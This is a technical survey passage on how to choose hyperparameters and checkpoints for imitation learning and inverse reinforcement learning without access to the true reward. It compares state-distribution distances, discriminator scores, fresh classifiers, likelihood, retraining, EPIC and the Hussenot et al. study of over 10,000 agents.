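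The random-network score is based on a copying error and doesn't require comparing pairs of states. The error comes from *Random Expert Distillation* (RED; Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019), and is the gap between the outputs of a fixed random network and those of a network trained to copy it. The paper interprets this error as an estimate of whether an input lies in the region the expert covers. An unfamiliar input can still have a low error by chance, so the networks produce several outputs, which are less likely to all match. The score would be useless if the trained network copied the random one perfectly everywhere, but Wang and colleagues did not see this in their experiments.

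Hussenot and colleagues adapted this idea to select hyperparameters. Their fixed network has four layers of 128 units, and the copying network has two. They trained the copying network for 100 passes over the demonstrations. The score for a state is exp(−‖f − f̂‖), where f and f̂ are the two networks' outputs, and is near 1 for states similar to those in the demonstrations. A policy's score is the average over its episodes.

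A policy can get a high score by staying in one familiar state, because the score doesn't depend on whether it visits the other demonstrated states. In the example, A, B and C visit only demonstrated states, so with a perfectly trained network all three would tie with the demonstrator. In practice, the network fits some states better than others, and a policy that stays in the state it fits best will score higher than the demonstrator. The same happens with MMD if we keep only the average similarity to the demonstrations. The demonstrator gets 0.51, A gets 0.55 and C, which never moves, gets 0.59. Likewise, Arulkumaran and Lillrank classify RED as a method that matches the expert's distribution but has no term that penalizes the policy's own distribution.

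A walking robot may be unable to stay still, since the demonstrated poses are mid-stride and a robot that freezes in one will fall over. The risk of a policy staying still is greater for arms, whose demonstrations often begin with a pause. Blondé and colleagues argue that a score trained only on expert data lacks negative examples, so their method also trains on the policy's states. This makes the score a kind of learned classifier, and its values are hard to compare across training runs.

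### Rollouts, demonstrations and actions

Two samples of states from the same demonstrator are never identical, so even a perfect policy has a distance above zero. More rollouts reduce this sampling error but require more computation. With 1,000-step episodes, ten rollouts and 11 demonstrations produce a table of 110 million distances, and 50 rollouts produce 550 million. Hussenot and colleagues used 50 rollouts for their other criteria but only ten for this one to limit computation. The sliced Wasserstein distance takes less computation because it projects the states onto many random lines, and on a line the optimal plan pairs the states in sorted order. With either distance, each candidate should get the same number of rollouts, from the same starting positions if possible.

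The demonstrations used for scoring don't have to be held out from training, because a policy that memorizes the demonstrated actions still has to reach the demonstrated states by itself. Hussenot and colleagues found little difference between scoring against training demonstrations and scoring against held-out ones, and suggest that it may be better to train on all of them.

When demonstrators solve a task in several ways, comparing pooled states penalizes a policy that always takes the same route, even if it always succeeds. Comparing each rollout with its nearest demonstration avoids this penalty, but can't detect that the policy has lost the other routes. For robots that learn to navigate around each other, *MIMIC-D* (2025) also keeps the routes separate, by treating each whole trajectory as one item and computing the Wasserstein distance between the policy's set of trajectories and the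 expert's.

The guarantee assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Many simulated walking tasks also penalize large motor commands, so a policy that reaches the right states with jerky commands could have a small state distance but a lower return. Comparing state-action pairs accounts for the commands, but then the action coordinates need scaling too, and differences in action increase the distance even when they don't lower the return.

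### Order in time

These scores ignore the order of the states. If the demonstrations visit states 0, 1, 2 and 3, a policy that visits them in reverse has a Wasserstein distance of zero from the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a similar case, in which a policy that reaches every subgoal in reverse gets the same transport reward as the correct one. The problem is worst when the states contain only camera images or positions. Simulated robots usually report velocities as well, which differ when a movement runs backward.

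One remedy is to compare pairs of successive states. The demonstration becomes (0,1), (1,2), (2,3), the reversed episode becomes (3,2), (2,1), (1,0), and the distance between them rises from 0 to √2 ≈ 1.41. The pairs capture the direction of each movement but not the order of longer stages.

Another approach is to allow matches only between states at similar times. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) does this and compares short windows of frames instead of single frames. The restriction works if the policy and the demonstrator move at similar speeds. Huey and colleagues show that when the demonstration contains a long pause, a slow policy that never reaches the later subgoals can score higher than one that finishes. Critical Interval MSE uses dynamic time warping to align actions. Dynamic time warping tolerates differences in speed, but it lets a policy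 wait at an intermediate subgoal for most of the episode without penalty.

Huey and colleagues propose a score that requires the policy to cover all the demonstrated frames in order. Let the match m be exp(−λd), where d is the distance between the policy's frame t and demonstrated frame j, and λ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The coverage K of the first j frames either stays at its previous value or becomes the coverage of the first j − 1 frames times the new match, whichever is larger:

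$$K_j(t) = \max\big(m_j(t)\,K_{j-1}(t),\; K_j(t-1)\big)$$

The reward at time t is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the match for the last one. With λ = 1, the reward at the end of the episode is 1 for the demonstrator, 0.37 for policy A, 0.007 for the reversed policy and 0.002 for B. Policies trained on this reward reached an average normalized return of 0.50 on ten MetaWorld tasks with misaligned demonstrations, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching reward. Huey and colleagues tested the reward for training policies, not for choosing among finished ones. The score is a product over all the demonstrated frames, so one frame that the policy never matches closely can make the whole score low.

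### Camera images and robot paths

Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of how similar two scenes are, since a small change in lighting can alter every pixel. Researchers instead use a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar scenes, and compute distances between embeddings.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses such a distance to detect failures on real robots. Its score, FLOAT, is the lowest transport cost between the embeddings of a rollout and those of any demonstration. The paper compares FLOAT with a familiarity score, the average distance from the current frame to its 50 nearest demonstrated frames. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. On hanging up a mug, FLOAT reached 80% and the familiarity score 52%. On pouring marbles, they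 reached 95% and 65%. This suggests that comparing whole trajectories helps. The paper also reports that FLOAT averaged nearly 95% in the main test on four tasks. That figure must come from other runs, because the mug and marble results above would limit a four-task average to 94%.

FLOAT detects failures of one policy, whereas choosing hyperparameters requires ranking several. It needs successful rollouts, which are level 3 information, to set its alarm threshold, but ranking policies by average distance would need no threshold. A more serious problem is that FLOAT uses the policy's own image encoder. If each candidate has its own encoder, the distances aren't comparable, and an encoder that maps every image to nearly the same embedding would produce a distance near zero. For selection, all candidates should share one fixed encoder. Even then, pauses can distort the score. FLOAT raised a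 false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but eventually hung it up.

The path of the robot's hand is easier to compare than images. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these paths for four policies in 2,400 simulated rollouts without visual disturbances, after stretching every path to the same duration and aligning them by dynamic time warping. Successful rollouts were typically 1.67 cm from demonstrations of the same task, and failed ones 3.74 cm. The demonstrations were 1.64 cm from each other, which is a reference for how close a policy can be expected to get.

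Part of this gap comes from the rule for ending episodes. The simulator stopped a rollout as soon as it succeeded, typically after 102 actions, while failures ran for all 240. When Lin and colleagues compared pairs of policies over only the first 72 actions, the gap between pairs in which both succeeded and pairs in which one failed shrank to 39% of its full-episode size. A practitioner without a success signal could not stop successful rollouts early, and so should expect a smaller gap than the published one.

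Path distances may also be better at measuring progress than success. *H-JEPA* (2026), which plans robot movements from images, tests a score based on the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person and a dog walk along two paths without turning back. In a simulated drawer-closing task, the score ranked episodes by how far the drawer had closed. In a cube-grasping task, no episode below a certain score succeeded, but above that level the score did not predict which episodes would succeed. Planning at several levels improved the path score only slightly but greatly improved grasping success, because a robot can follow most of the expert's path and still miss the cube.

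## Scores from the discriminator and the learned reward

Adversarial imitation and PWIL already compute a reward for every step of a rollout to train the policy. The sum of this reward over an episode is the imitation return. It seems a natural way to choose between runs, since the policy is trained to increase it and computing it requires only unscored rollouts (level 2).

For adversarial methods, there is also a theoretical argument. Let e(x) be how often the demonstrator produces a state-action pair x, and p(x) how often the policy does. A perfect discriminator that has seen equal amounts of both outputs D = e/(e + p), so

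$$\log D(x) - \log(1-D(x)) = \log\frac{e(x)}{p(x)}$$

The right-hand side, averaged over the policy's own pairs, is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures mismatch and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If every discriminator were optimal, the policy closest to the demonstrator would therefore have the highest imitation return per step. But as Orsini and colleagues note, the link to a divergence assumes an optimal discriminator. The discriminators in a sweep fall short of optimal to different degrees, because the sweep varies the settings that determine how good they are.

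### A weak discriminator gives high scores

Suppose two runs in a sweep both use the reward log D − log(1−D). In the first, the discriminator learns so slowly that it still outputs 0.5 for every pair, and the policy has learned nothing useful. This policy scores log(0.5/0.5) = 0 per step. In the second, the policy walks almost like the demonstrator, but a strong discriminator still detects small differences and outputs 0.2. This policy scores log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39 per step, or about −1,390 over 1,000 steps, so the tuner picks the first run. A perfect policy facing a perfect discriminator would also score 0, so a score of 0 can mean that the policy matches the demonstrator or that it has learned nothing useful.

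Such differences are likely in practice. Hussenot and colleagues varied the discriminator's learning rate by a factor of 300 in their sweep. Discarding the runs with slow discriminators wouldn't solve the problem, because a low learning rate can be a good choice. When Orsini and colleagues used no regularizer, the lowest discriminator learning rate in their main experiment worked best.

Choosing a checkpoint within one run has the same difficulty. At first, the discriminator can't distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's, so the untrained policy scores about 0 per step. The score drops as the discriminator learns and recovers as the policy improves, but it may never get back above its starting value, in which case the first checkpoint would have the highest imitation return.

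The scale of the score changes too. Hussenot and colleagues let the sweep choose among three reward formulas, which give different values for the same D:

| Reward per step | D = 0.5 | D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1−D) | 0 | −1.39 |
| −log(1−D) | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| log D | −0.69 | −1.61 |

In the PWIL experiments, the reward multiplier α ranged from 0.5 to 10. A policy that earns only a tenth of the maximum reward with α = 10 gets 1 per step, twice as much as a perfect policy with α = 0.5. These scores are easy to make comparable, because PWIL's reward rule doesn't change during training and can be recomputed for all candidates with the same α and β. For adversarial rewards, a common formula isn't enough, because each candidate still has a different discriminator.

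Scoring every candidate with the discriminator from one run doesn't help either. That discriminator was trained on the mistakes of its own run's policy, so it may score that policy too low and miss the mistakes of other policies.

### Longer episodes collect more reward

The always-positive reward −log(1−D) favors long episodes in selection, as it does in training. Suppose an arm must reach a target. Policy A reaches it in 300 steps, moving so much like the demonstrator that D = 0.5 throughout, and scores 208. Policy B wanders for 1,000 steps with D = 0.2 and scores 223, so it ranks higher. The always-negative reward log D favors short episodes. Under it, a policy that ends the episode after 50 steps by dropping the object, with D = 0.2, scores −80 and ranks above A, which scores −208.

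*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) introduced absorbing states to counteract this bias, but Hussenot and colleagues turned them on in some runs of their sweep and off in others, so the correction differed between candidates. Dividing by the number of steps would put A ahead of B again, but it would also fail to penalize a walking robot for falling after 50 steps of good imitation.

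### Training a fresh classifier

A fairer comparison is to freeze each policy, collect its rollouts, and train a new classifier to tell them from the demonstrations, using the same recipe for every candidate. The lower the classifier's accuracy on data it hasn't seen, the better the imitation. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps:

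1. Label the examples from one sample 0 and those from the other 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier f on the training set to output the probability of label 1.
4. Compute the accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the accuracy with what chance would produce if both samples came from the same distribution.

For n test examples z with labels l, the accuracy is

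$$\hat t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[f(z_i) > 1/2] = l_i\,\big]$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Someone choosing hyperparameters can skip the last step, because no candidate will match the demonstrator exactly and only the order matters.

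The accuracy of the best possible classifier limits how far a policy's average reward per step can be from the demonstrator's. If that accuracy is 60%, the difference is at most 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 20% of the reward's range, for any reward that depends only on what the classifier sees. Unlike the Wasserstein bound, this bound holds even if the reward changes abruptly, as when a peg drops into its hole. A real classifier may miss differences that the best one would find, so a bound calculated from its accuracy may not hold.

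With robot data, the split must keep whole episodes together, as with action error, and the classes must stay balanced. If the demonstrations last 1,000 steps and the policy falls after 50, a classifier that labels every step "demonstration" is right 95% of the time without having learned to distinguish the two.

### Few demonstrations and irrelevant cues

With only a few demonstrations, a classifier can memorize them and fail on new ones. Its test accuracy then falls toward 50%, which makes a bad policy look good. A weak discriminator causes the same problem, but here all candidates are affected under the same training recipe. The accuracy is also noisier than it would be if every state were independent. Five held-out demonstrations and five rollouts may contain 10,000 states but only ten independent episodes, and for ten independent examples the standard deviation of the accuracy is 16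 percentage points. Holding out each demonstration in turn and averaging the results uses the data better.

Two checks can show whether a classifier works. Its accuracy should be about 50% when it tries to tell one half of the demonstrations from the other, and nearly 100% when it tries to tell the demonstrations from the behavior of an untrained policy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and more flexible classifiers did not help noticeably in their experiments.

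The opposite failure is a classifier that is almost always right, however good the generator. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used their test to compare generative adversarial networks that produced images of bedrooms and faces, varying the training time and the sizes of both networks. Classifiers given raw pixels were almost perfectly accurate for every generator, because all the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. When the classifiers were given features from a network pretrained on natural photographs, their scores separated good generators from poor ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab judged this by looking at the images, and acknowledged that an objective evaluation was difficult.

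Imitation offers many such cues. A person's hand trembles and pauses, while a policy's commands may be smooth, so a classifier given the actions can recognize the policy regardless of how well it does the task. Orsini and colleagues' results suggest that discriminators overfit more easily to quirks in human demonstrations than to quirks in demonstrations from trained programs. Even a classifier given only positions might reach 100% accuracy both on a policy that stays one millimeter to the left of the demonstrated path and on one that never leaves the table, whereas the Wasserstein distance would differ clearly between the two. Restricting the classifier to task-relevant quantities, or adding a little noise to both samples, makes it less sensitive to tiny differences, but someone has to choose the quantities or the amount of noise.

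If the classifiers for many candidates still reach 100% accuracy, accuracy can't rank those candidates. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest using the area under the classifier's training curve, which reflects how quickly it learned to tell the samples apart. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers. Similarly, averaging log D − log(1−D) on unseen rollouts would give a version of the imitation return in which every candidate is scored by a classifier trained in the same way.

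No imitation study appears to have tested a fresh classifier as a criterion for choosing hyperparameters, and Hussenot and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. The case for using one to choose a policy therefore rests on theory and on experiments with images. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a related method that trains classifiers on a policy's rollouts to judge the quality of demonstrations. The rollouts are labelled as successes or failures, which is level 3 information. To guard against overfitting, the method trains a separate classifier on the rollouts of each checkpoint except the last, and validates them all on the last checkpoint's rollouts.

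### Likelihood under a learned reward

The goal of inverse reinforcement learning is to recover a reward function that practitioners can later use to train policies in new conditions. A hyperparameter sweep therefore produces candidate reward functions, and practitioners need a way to score them without knowing the true reward.

One option is to work out how someone pursuing the learned reward would behave and check whether this predicts the held-out demonstrations. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the policy that a reward implies under this model:

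$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

This form applies to a finite set of actions. The setting β determines how often the demonstrator is expected to choose a less rewarding action. The score is the average log-probability of the held-out actions.

Suppose β = 1 and a learned reward gives Q = 2 for turning left and Q = 1 for turning right. The implied probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the demonstrator turned left three times out of four, the average log-likelihood is −0.56. Multiplying the reward by ten gives Q values of 20 and 10, so turning right becomes almost impossible and the score drops to −2.50. Exaggerating the scale can raise an imitation return, but it lowers the score here because every candidate must predict the same actions.

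In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, the difference in expected log-likelihood between two rewards equals the difference in KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and those of the implied policies. But computing Q for this likelihood requires a model of how actions change the state and solving the planning problem for each candidate reward, which is manageable on a map divided into cells but difficult for a humanoid. Researchers can instead use the likelihood under the policy trained alongside the reward, but this scores the policy rather than the reward.

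A study of Arctic shipping shows that likelihood can diverge far from a reward's usefulness. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers, on a map of hexagonal cells about 7 kilometers wide. They scored each method on ships it had not seen, then froze each reward, trained a policy on it from scratch, and measured how often that policy reached the destination.

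| Source of the reward | Log-likelihood per decision | New policies reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL, original code | −1.29 | 35% ± 24 |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 62% ± 11 |
| AIRL, standard form | −1.43 | 81% ± 6 |
| AIRL, simplified form | −1.49 | 59% ± 1 |
| PEMIRL, modified for stability | −1.62 | 59% ± 5 |
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 18% |
| Random moves | −1.90 | 9% |

The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds. GAIL is Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. AIRL is a variant designed to recover a reusable reward, and PEMIRL extends AIRL with a learned description of each ship.

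Likelihood correctly ranks the linear reward last, but it ranks the original PEMIRL code first, and that choice has a regret of 46 percentage points. The rank correlation over the six learned rewards is only about 0.3. The original code's objective includes a term that imitates the demonstrated actions directly, and its likelihood is about the same as behavioral cloning's (−1.26), so the score is weak evidence about the reward. That reward also drifted to magnitudes of around 1,000 during training, which may explain why new policies had trouble learning from it.

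When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues instead used the rewards to reconstruct whole routes, the linear reward produced the most realistic ones, at about 77% of the true length. Simplified AIRL and modified PEMIRL produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. Six rewards on one map are too few to show how often the criteria disagree. Likelihood may still work well for choosing between versions of one method. The team used it this way, keeping the linear reward from iteration 40 of 200 because it best predicted the validation voyages.

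### Retraining on the frozen reward

A learned reward is meant for training new policies, so retraining tests it directly. The policy trained alongside the reward is a poor substitute for this test because it can perform worse or better than new policies would. In the Arctic study, the policy trained jointly with modified PEMIRL reached the destination in 4.2% of voyages, against 59.2% for new policies trained on the same reward. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite problem with simulated robots. New policies trained on rewards from a standard adversarial method fell far short of the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from, and on Ant their true return was negative.

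An adversarial reward can work poorly for training a new policy, probably because it only had to correct the policy it was learned alongside. Once that policy stops falling over, the discriminator gets fewer examples of falls and may stop penalizing them, but a new policy falls over at first. Sapora and colleagues got much better results by keeping data from all earlier policies, averaging several discriminators, and occasionally restarting the policy during training.

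McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, saw a similar effect in rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectory segments. On HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer while the reward was being learned improved that policy but worsened new policies trained on that reward. The researchers suspect that the comparisons came to include too few examples of poor behavior. In a small grid world, averaging five reward networks instead of using one prevented failures in new policies but barely affected the original policy, so evaluating only the original policy would have given no reason to prefer five networks.

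Testing whether a learned reward can train a new policy matters only if the reward will be used again. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that someone who needs a policy for the training environment can keep the original one and discard the reward. It would be a mistake to reject that policy because its reward fails to train another.

Retraining also still requires a criterion for judging the new policies. The ship study counted arrivals, which a practitioner could do too because each voyage has a known destination. Sapora and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues used the true return. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), which retrains policies after changing physics such as the mass of the robot's body, also used it. Without the true return, one could compare the new policies' states with the demonstrations, using a Wasserstein distance or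 a newly trained classifier. This would require at least one full reinforcement learning run per candidate reward, and preferably several with different seeds.

The length of retraining needs to be fixed in advance, because choosing when to stop by looking at arrivals would bring the success rate back into the selection. With the linear shipping reward, arrivals peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5%, as the policy learned to linger in rewarding cells instead of finishing the voyage. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar decline in a simulated glucose-monitoring task when training ran much longer than it had while the reward was being learned, and recommends using the same number of steps in both cases.

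An easier test is to check whether the reward scores good trajectories higher than poor ones. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses this test on two high-dimensional manipulation tasks. The test requires knowing which trajectories are good, and a reward can pass it but still overvalue behavior that appears in none of them.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that when a learned reward is tested by training a new policy on it, a good reward can fail if the reinforcement learning algorithm can't optimize it, and a wrong reward can pass if its errors don't matter in the test environment. For example, if the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, a reward that swaps B and C still leads the policy to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst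 outcome.

### Why EPIC can't make the choice

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best, such as scale and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. This adds a bonus for progress and subtracts it when the progress is undone, so it can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy.

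EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form in which any shaping cancels out:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random from fixed distributions. It then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a broad set of transitions. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If one of the two is the true reward, a small distance limits how much true return a policy loses by optimizing the other. The limit is loose if the transitions compared differ from those the policies encounter.

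But someone tuning an imitation method doesn't have the true reward, so they can't measure a learned reward's distance from it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Later work, such as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), also compares two reward functions. Using any of these distances to pick the candidate closest to the true reward is oracle selection. Even then the choice could be poor, because *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where their values are unreliable. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the rewards behind language models, adds that a reward can match the true one on average and still differ where it most affects training.

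When the true reward isn't available, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between the candidates and looking for clusters. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar answer. This argument is more convincing when the methods and data differ than in a sweep, where every candidate learns from the same demonstrations. If the demonstrator always worked under bright light, 18 of 25 configurations might learn to reward brightness, and they would form the largest cluster.

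## How well the criteria choose: a comparison of more than 10,000 agents

The broadest test of these criteria is still the 2021 study by Hussenot and colleagues. They applied action error, state divergence, the random-network score and the imitation return to the same trained policies, then compared the true returns of the policies each one selected. Selecting by state divergence gave the best results, and selecting by the imitation return usually gave the worst. Later work supports parts of this result, but nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison.

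### A hundred simulated practitioners

The study covers behavioral cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL on nine simulated tasks. Five are locomotion tasks (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid). The other four are manipulation tasks from the Adroit benchmark, in which a five-fingered hand turns a pen to a target orientation, carries an object to a target position, opens a door or hammers a nail. The learner had 11 demonstrations for each locomotion task and 20 for each manipulation task.

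Hussenot and colleagues trained 100 random configurations with each of five seeds for every pair of algorithm and task, giving 500 agents per pair and 13,500 in all. The adversarial and PWIL agents each trained for a million simulator steps. The researchers evaluated every agent 20 times during training, using 50 episodes per evaluation (ten for state divergence).

They then simulated a person tuning an algorithm:

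1. Draw 25 of the 100 configurations at random.
2. Take the final policy from each of those 25 training runs.
3. Keep the policy that the criterion ranks first.
4. Look up its true return, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

Twenty draws for each of the five seeds give 100 simulated practitioners. Each one keeps a finished policy without retraining it, so a criterion gets credit for selecting a run that went well by luck. The results are therefore better evidence for someone who needs one working policy than for someone who wants settings that will work again with a new seed.

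The 100 practitioners are also far from independent, because the 20 who share a seed draw from the same 100 runs. Whatever order a criterion puts those runs in, the chance that a draw of 25 includes at least one of its top five is

$$1 - \frac{75\cdot 74\cdot 73\cdot 72\cdot 71}{100\cdot 99\cdot 98\cdot 97\cdot 96} \approx 77\%$$

About three quarters of the practitioners therefore get one of the same five policies per seed. The published ranges show how much the result depends on the draw, but they reveal little about how it would change with newly trained agents.

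### Results by criterion

The main results are plotted as bars without printed values, so the figures here are approximate. Selecting both the algorithm and the configuration by state divergence gave policies that averaged about 1, roughly the demonstrator's return, on both groups of tasks. State divergence was also the best substitute for the true return within each algorithm.

For each algorithm on the manipulation tasks, choosing hyperparameters by the true return still did much better than using any substitute. Part of that gap doesn't matter for imitation, because selecting by the true return sometimes yielded policies that clearly beat the demonstrator, such as a cloned policy on the pen task. Hussenot and colleagues regard this as an artifact of selection, since all three algorithms try only to copy the demonstrator.

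Action error did worse than state divergence, but the agents chosen using it still reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's score on some pairs of algorithm and task.

The random-network score worked well on locomotion, though not as well as state divergence, and was noticeably weaker on manipulation. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that it needs adapting to tasks whose starting states vary more. This is plausible because the score measures how familiar the states are. If the target is somewhere new in each episode, even a good policy will pass through states that 20 demonstrations didn't cover.

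The imitation return was usually a worse criterion than action error, except for PWIL on locomotion, where the two were about equal. For adversarial imitation, the likely cause is that scores from different discriminators aren't comparable. For PWIL, the suspected cause is that the bound given by the greedy transport plan is too loose. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) compares several approximations on the same trajectories and finds that the Sinkhorn method, with little enough regularization, gives a tighter upper bound than PWIL's greedy plan. This supports the premise that the greedy bound is loose, but PWIL's varying reward scale could also have spoiled the ranking. Only rescoring the policies with one fixed scale would separate the two explanations.

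For both action error and state divergence, training demonstrations worked about as well as held-out ones. They sometimes worked better, perhaps because there were more of them. The result for action error is harder to trust beyond the study, because the training loss was so misleading for Cowling's ACT models.

### Choosing a checkpoint and an algorithm

Hussenot and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 20 checkpoints of each run as candidates, which raised the number of policies from 25 to 500. When they selected by state divergence, this almost always helped, unless the final policies had already nearly solved the task. The largest gains were for PWIL on the manipulation tasks. With less reliable criteria, the wider choice sometimes lowered the return. Having more candidates makes it more likely that a bad policy will happen to score well on a poor criterion, so someone who can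 use only action error may do better to keep the last checkpoint.

Researchers can also use the same criterion to choose between algorithms. Choosing by state divergence gave returns comparable to those of the best algorithm. Choosing by action error gave about the same returns as behavioral cloning, even on tasks where cloning wasn't best. This is because cloning minimizes action error directly, which gives it an advantage on that criterion that doesn't necessarily carry over to the task. In a plot of all the partly trained models, nearly all of those with the lowest action error are cloned policies, although other policies have higher returns.

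The results give little sign that state divergence favors PWIL, although PWIL minimizes a bound on a Wasserstein distance and so might be expected to benefit in the same way. PWIL was the weakest of the three algorithms on manipulation, so a criterion strongly biased toward it would have done badly there when choosing among all three. The agents that state divergence chose still matched the demonstrator on average.

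### Settings borrowed from other tasks

The study also tested the level 4 approach of borrowing a configuration from tasks with a known reward. The more source tasks the tuner used, the better the configuration did. But even when the tuner used every other task in the same group, the borrowed configuration did worse than one chosen by state divergence on the new task.

State divergence requires training all 25 configurations on the new task, while a borrowed configuration needs only one run. But that run may be unlucky, and state divergence can pass over unlucky runs. Hussenot and colleagues give this randomness as one possible reason why borrowing did worse, along with real differences in what each task needs.

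The table averages the entries in the matrices that Hussenot and colleagues published for pairs of tasks, scaled so that the demonstrator scores 1. In every case, the checkpoint was chosen by state divergence.

| Algorithm | New task | Settings tuned on the new task itself | Settings from another task in the same group | Settings from a task in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Locomotion | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
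| Behavioral cloning | Manipulation | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial imitation | Locomotion | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial imitation | Manipulation | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| PWIL | Locomotion | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| PWIL | Manipulation | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The paper concludes that settings transfer better within a group than between groups. On these averages, that holds in three of the six rows, while in the other three the opposite group was a slightly better source. The text also says that behavioral cloning's settings transfer very well from manipulation to locomotion but not the other way around. The matrix shows the reverse, with 0.37 from manipulation to locomotion and 0.85 from locomotion to manipulation. That claim would fit adversarial imitation and PWIL. The matrix's labels are probably right, because the highest value in every column is for settings tuned on that column's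 own task, as expected if the columns are the new tasks.

The door task suggests why cloning's settings transfer in only one direction. Cloned policies scored between 1.00 and 1.05 on it wherever their settings came from. If nearly every reasonable configuration opens the door, ranking first there is weak evidence that a configuration will do well on other tasks. The configuration that ranked first averaged only 0.29 on the locomotion tasks. A source task has to be hard enough to separate good settings from mediocre ones.

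Adversarial settings tuned on the hardest manipulation task, carrying an object to a target, transferred well to the other three, scoring 0.98, 0.93 and 1.00. Settings tuned on Hopper, one of the simpler locomotion tasks, scored 0.17 or less on all four manipulation tasks. But tuning on a hard task doesn't guarantee good transfer, since adversarial settings tuned on Humanoid scored only 0.23 on Ant.

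Cloning lost the least performance with settings borrowed from other tasks, which Hussenot and colleagues attribute to its simplicity. PWIL is more sensitive to its settings than Dadashi and colleagues suggested. They wrote that it needs little tuning because it has two hyperparameters, but they did not count those of the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm. On the object-carrying task, PWIL scored at most 0.14 with settings borrowed from another task, and only 0.27 with settings tuned on the task itself.

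Taking the checkpoint from the training step that had been best on other tasks was almost always worse than taking the last checkpoint.

### How far the evidence reaches

Hussenot and colleagues report in an appendix that state divergence also has the highest rank correlation with the true return and the highest ROC-AUC. For this test, they collected policies from different stages of training and rebalanced them so that their returns were spread evenly from bad to good. That makes ranking easier than at the end of a real sweep, where the choice is often among several decent policies.

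A criterion correlates more strongly with the true return when the policies being compared differ widely in return. Suppose a criterion equals the true return plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its correlation with the true return is 0.89 over policies with returns spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only 0.36 over those between 0.8 and 1, because the noise is then larger than the typical difference between policies. The experiment with simulated practitioners avoids this problem by sampling from the sweep's actual distribution of agents, so it deserves more weight than the correlations.

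That experiment includes the true return as an upper reference but no randomly chosen configuration as a lower one. Where most configurations work, as with cloning on the door task, a random pick would also score well. A score near 1 on an easy task therefore doesn't show that the criterion helped, though the differences between criteria are still informative.

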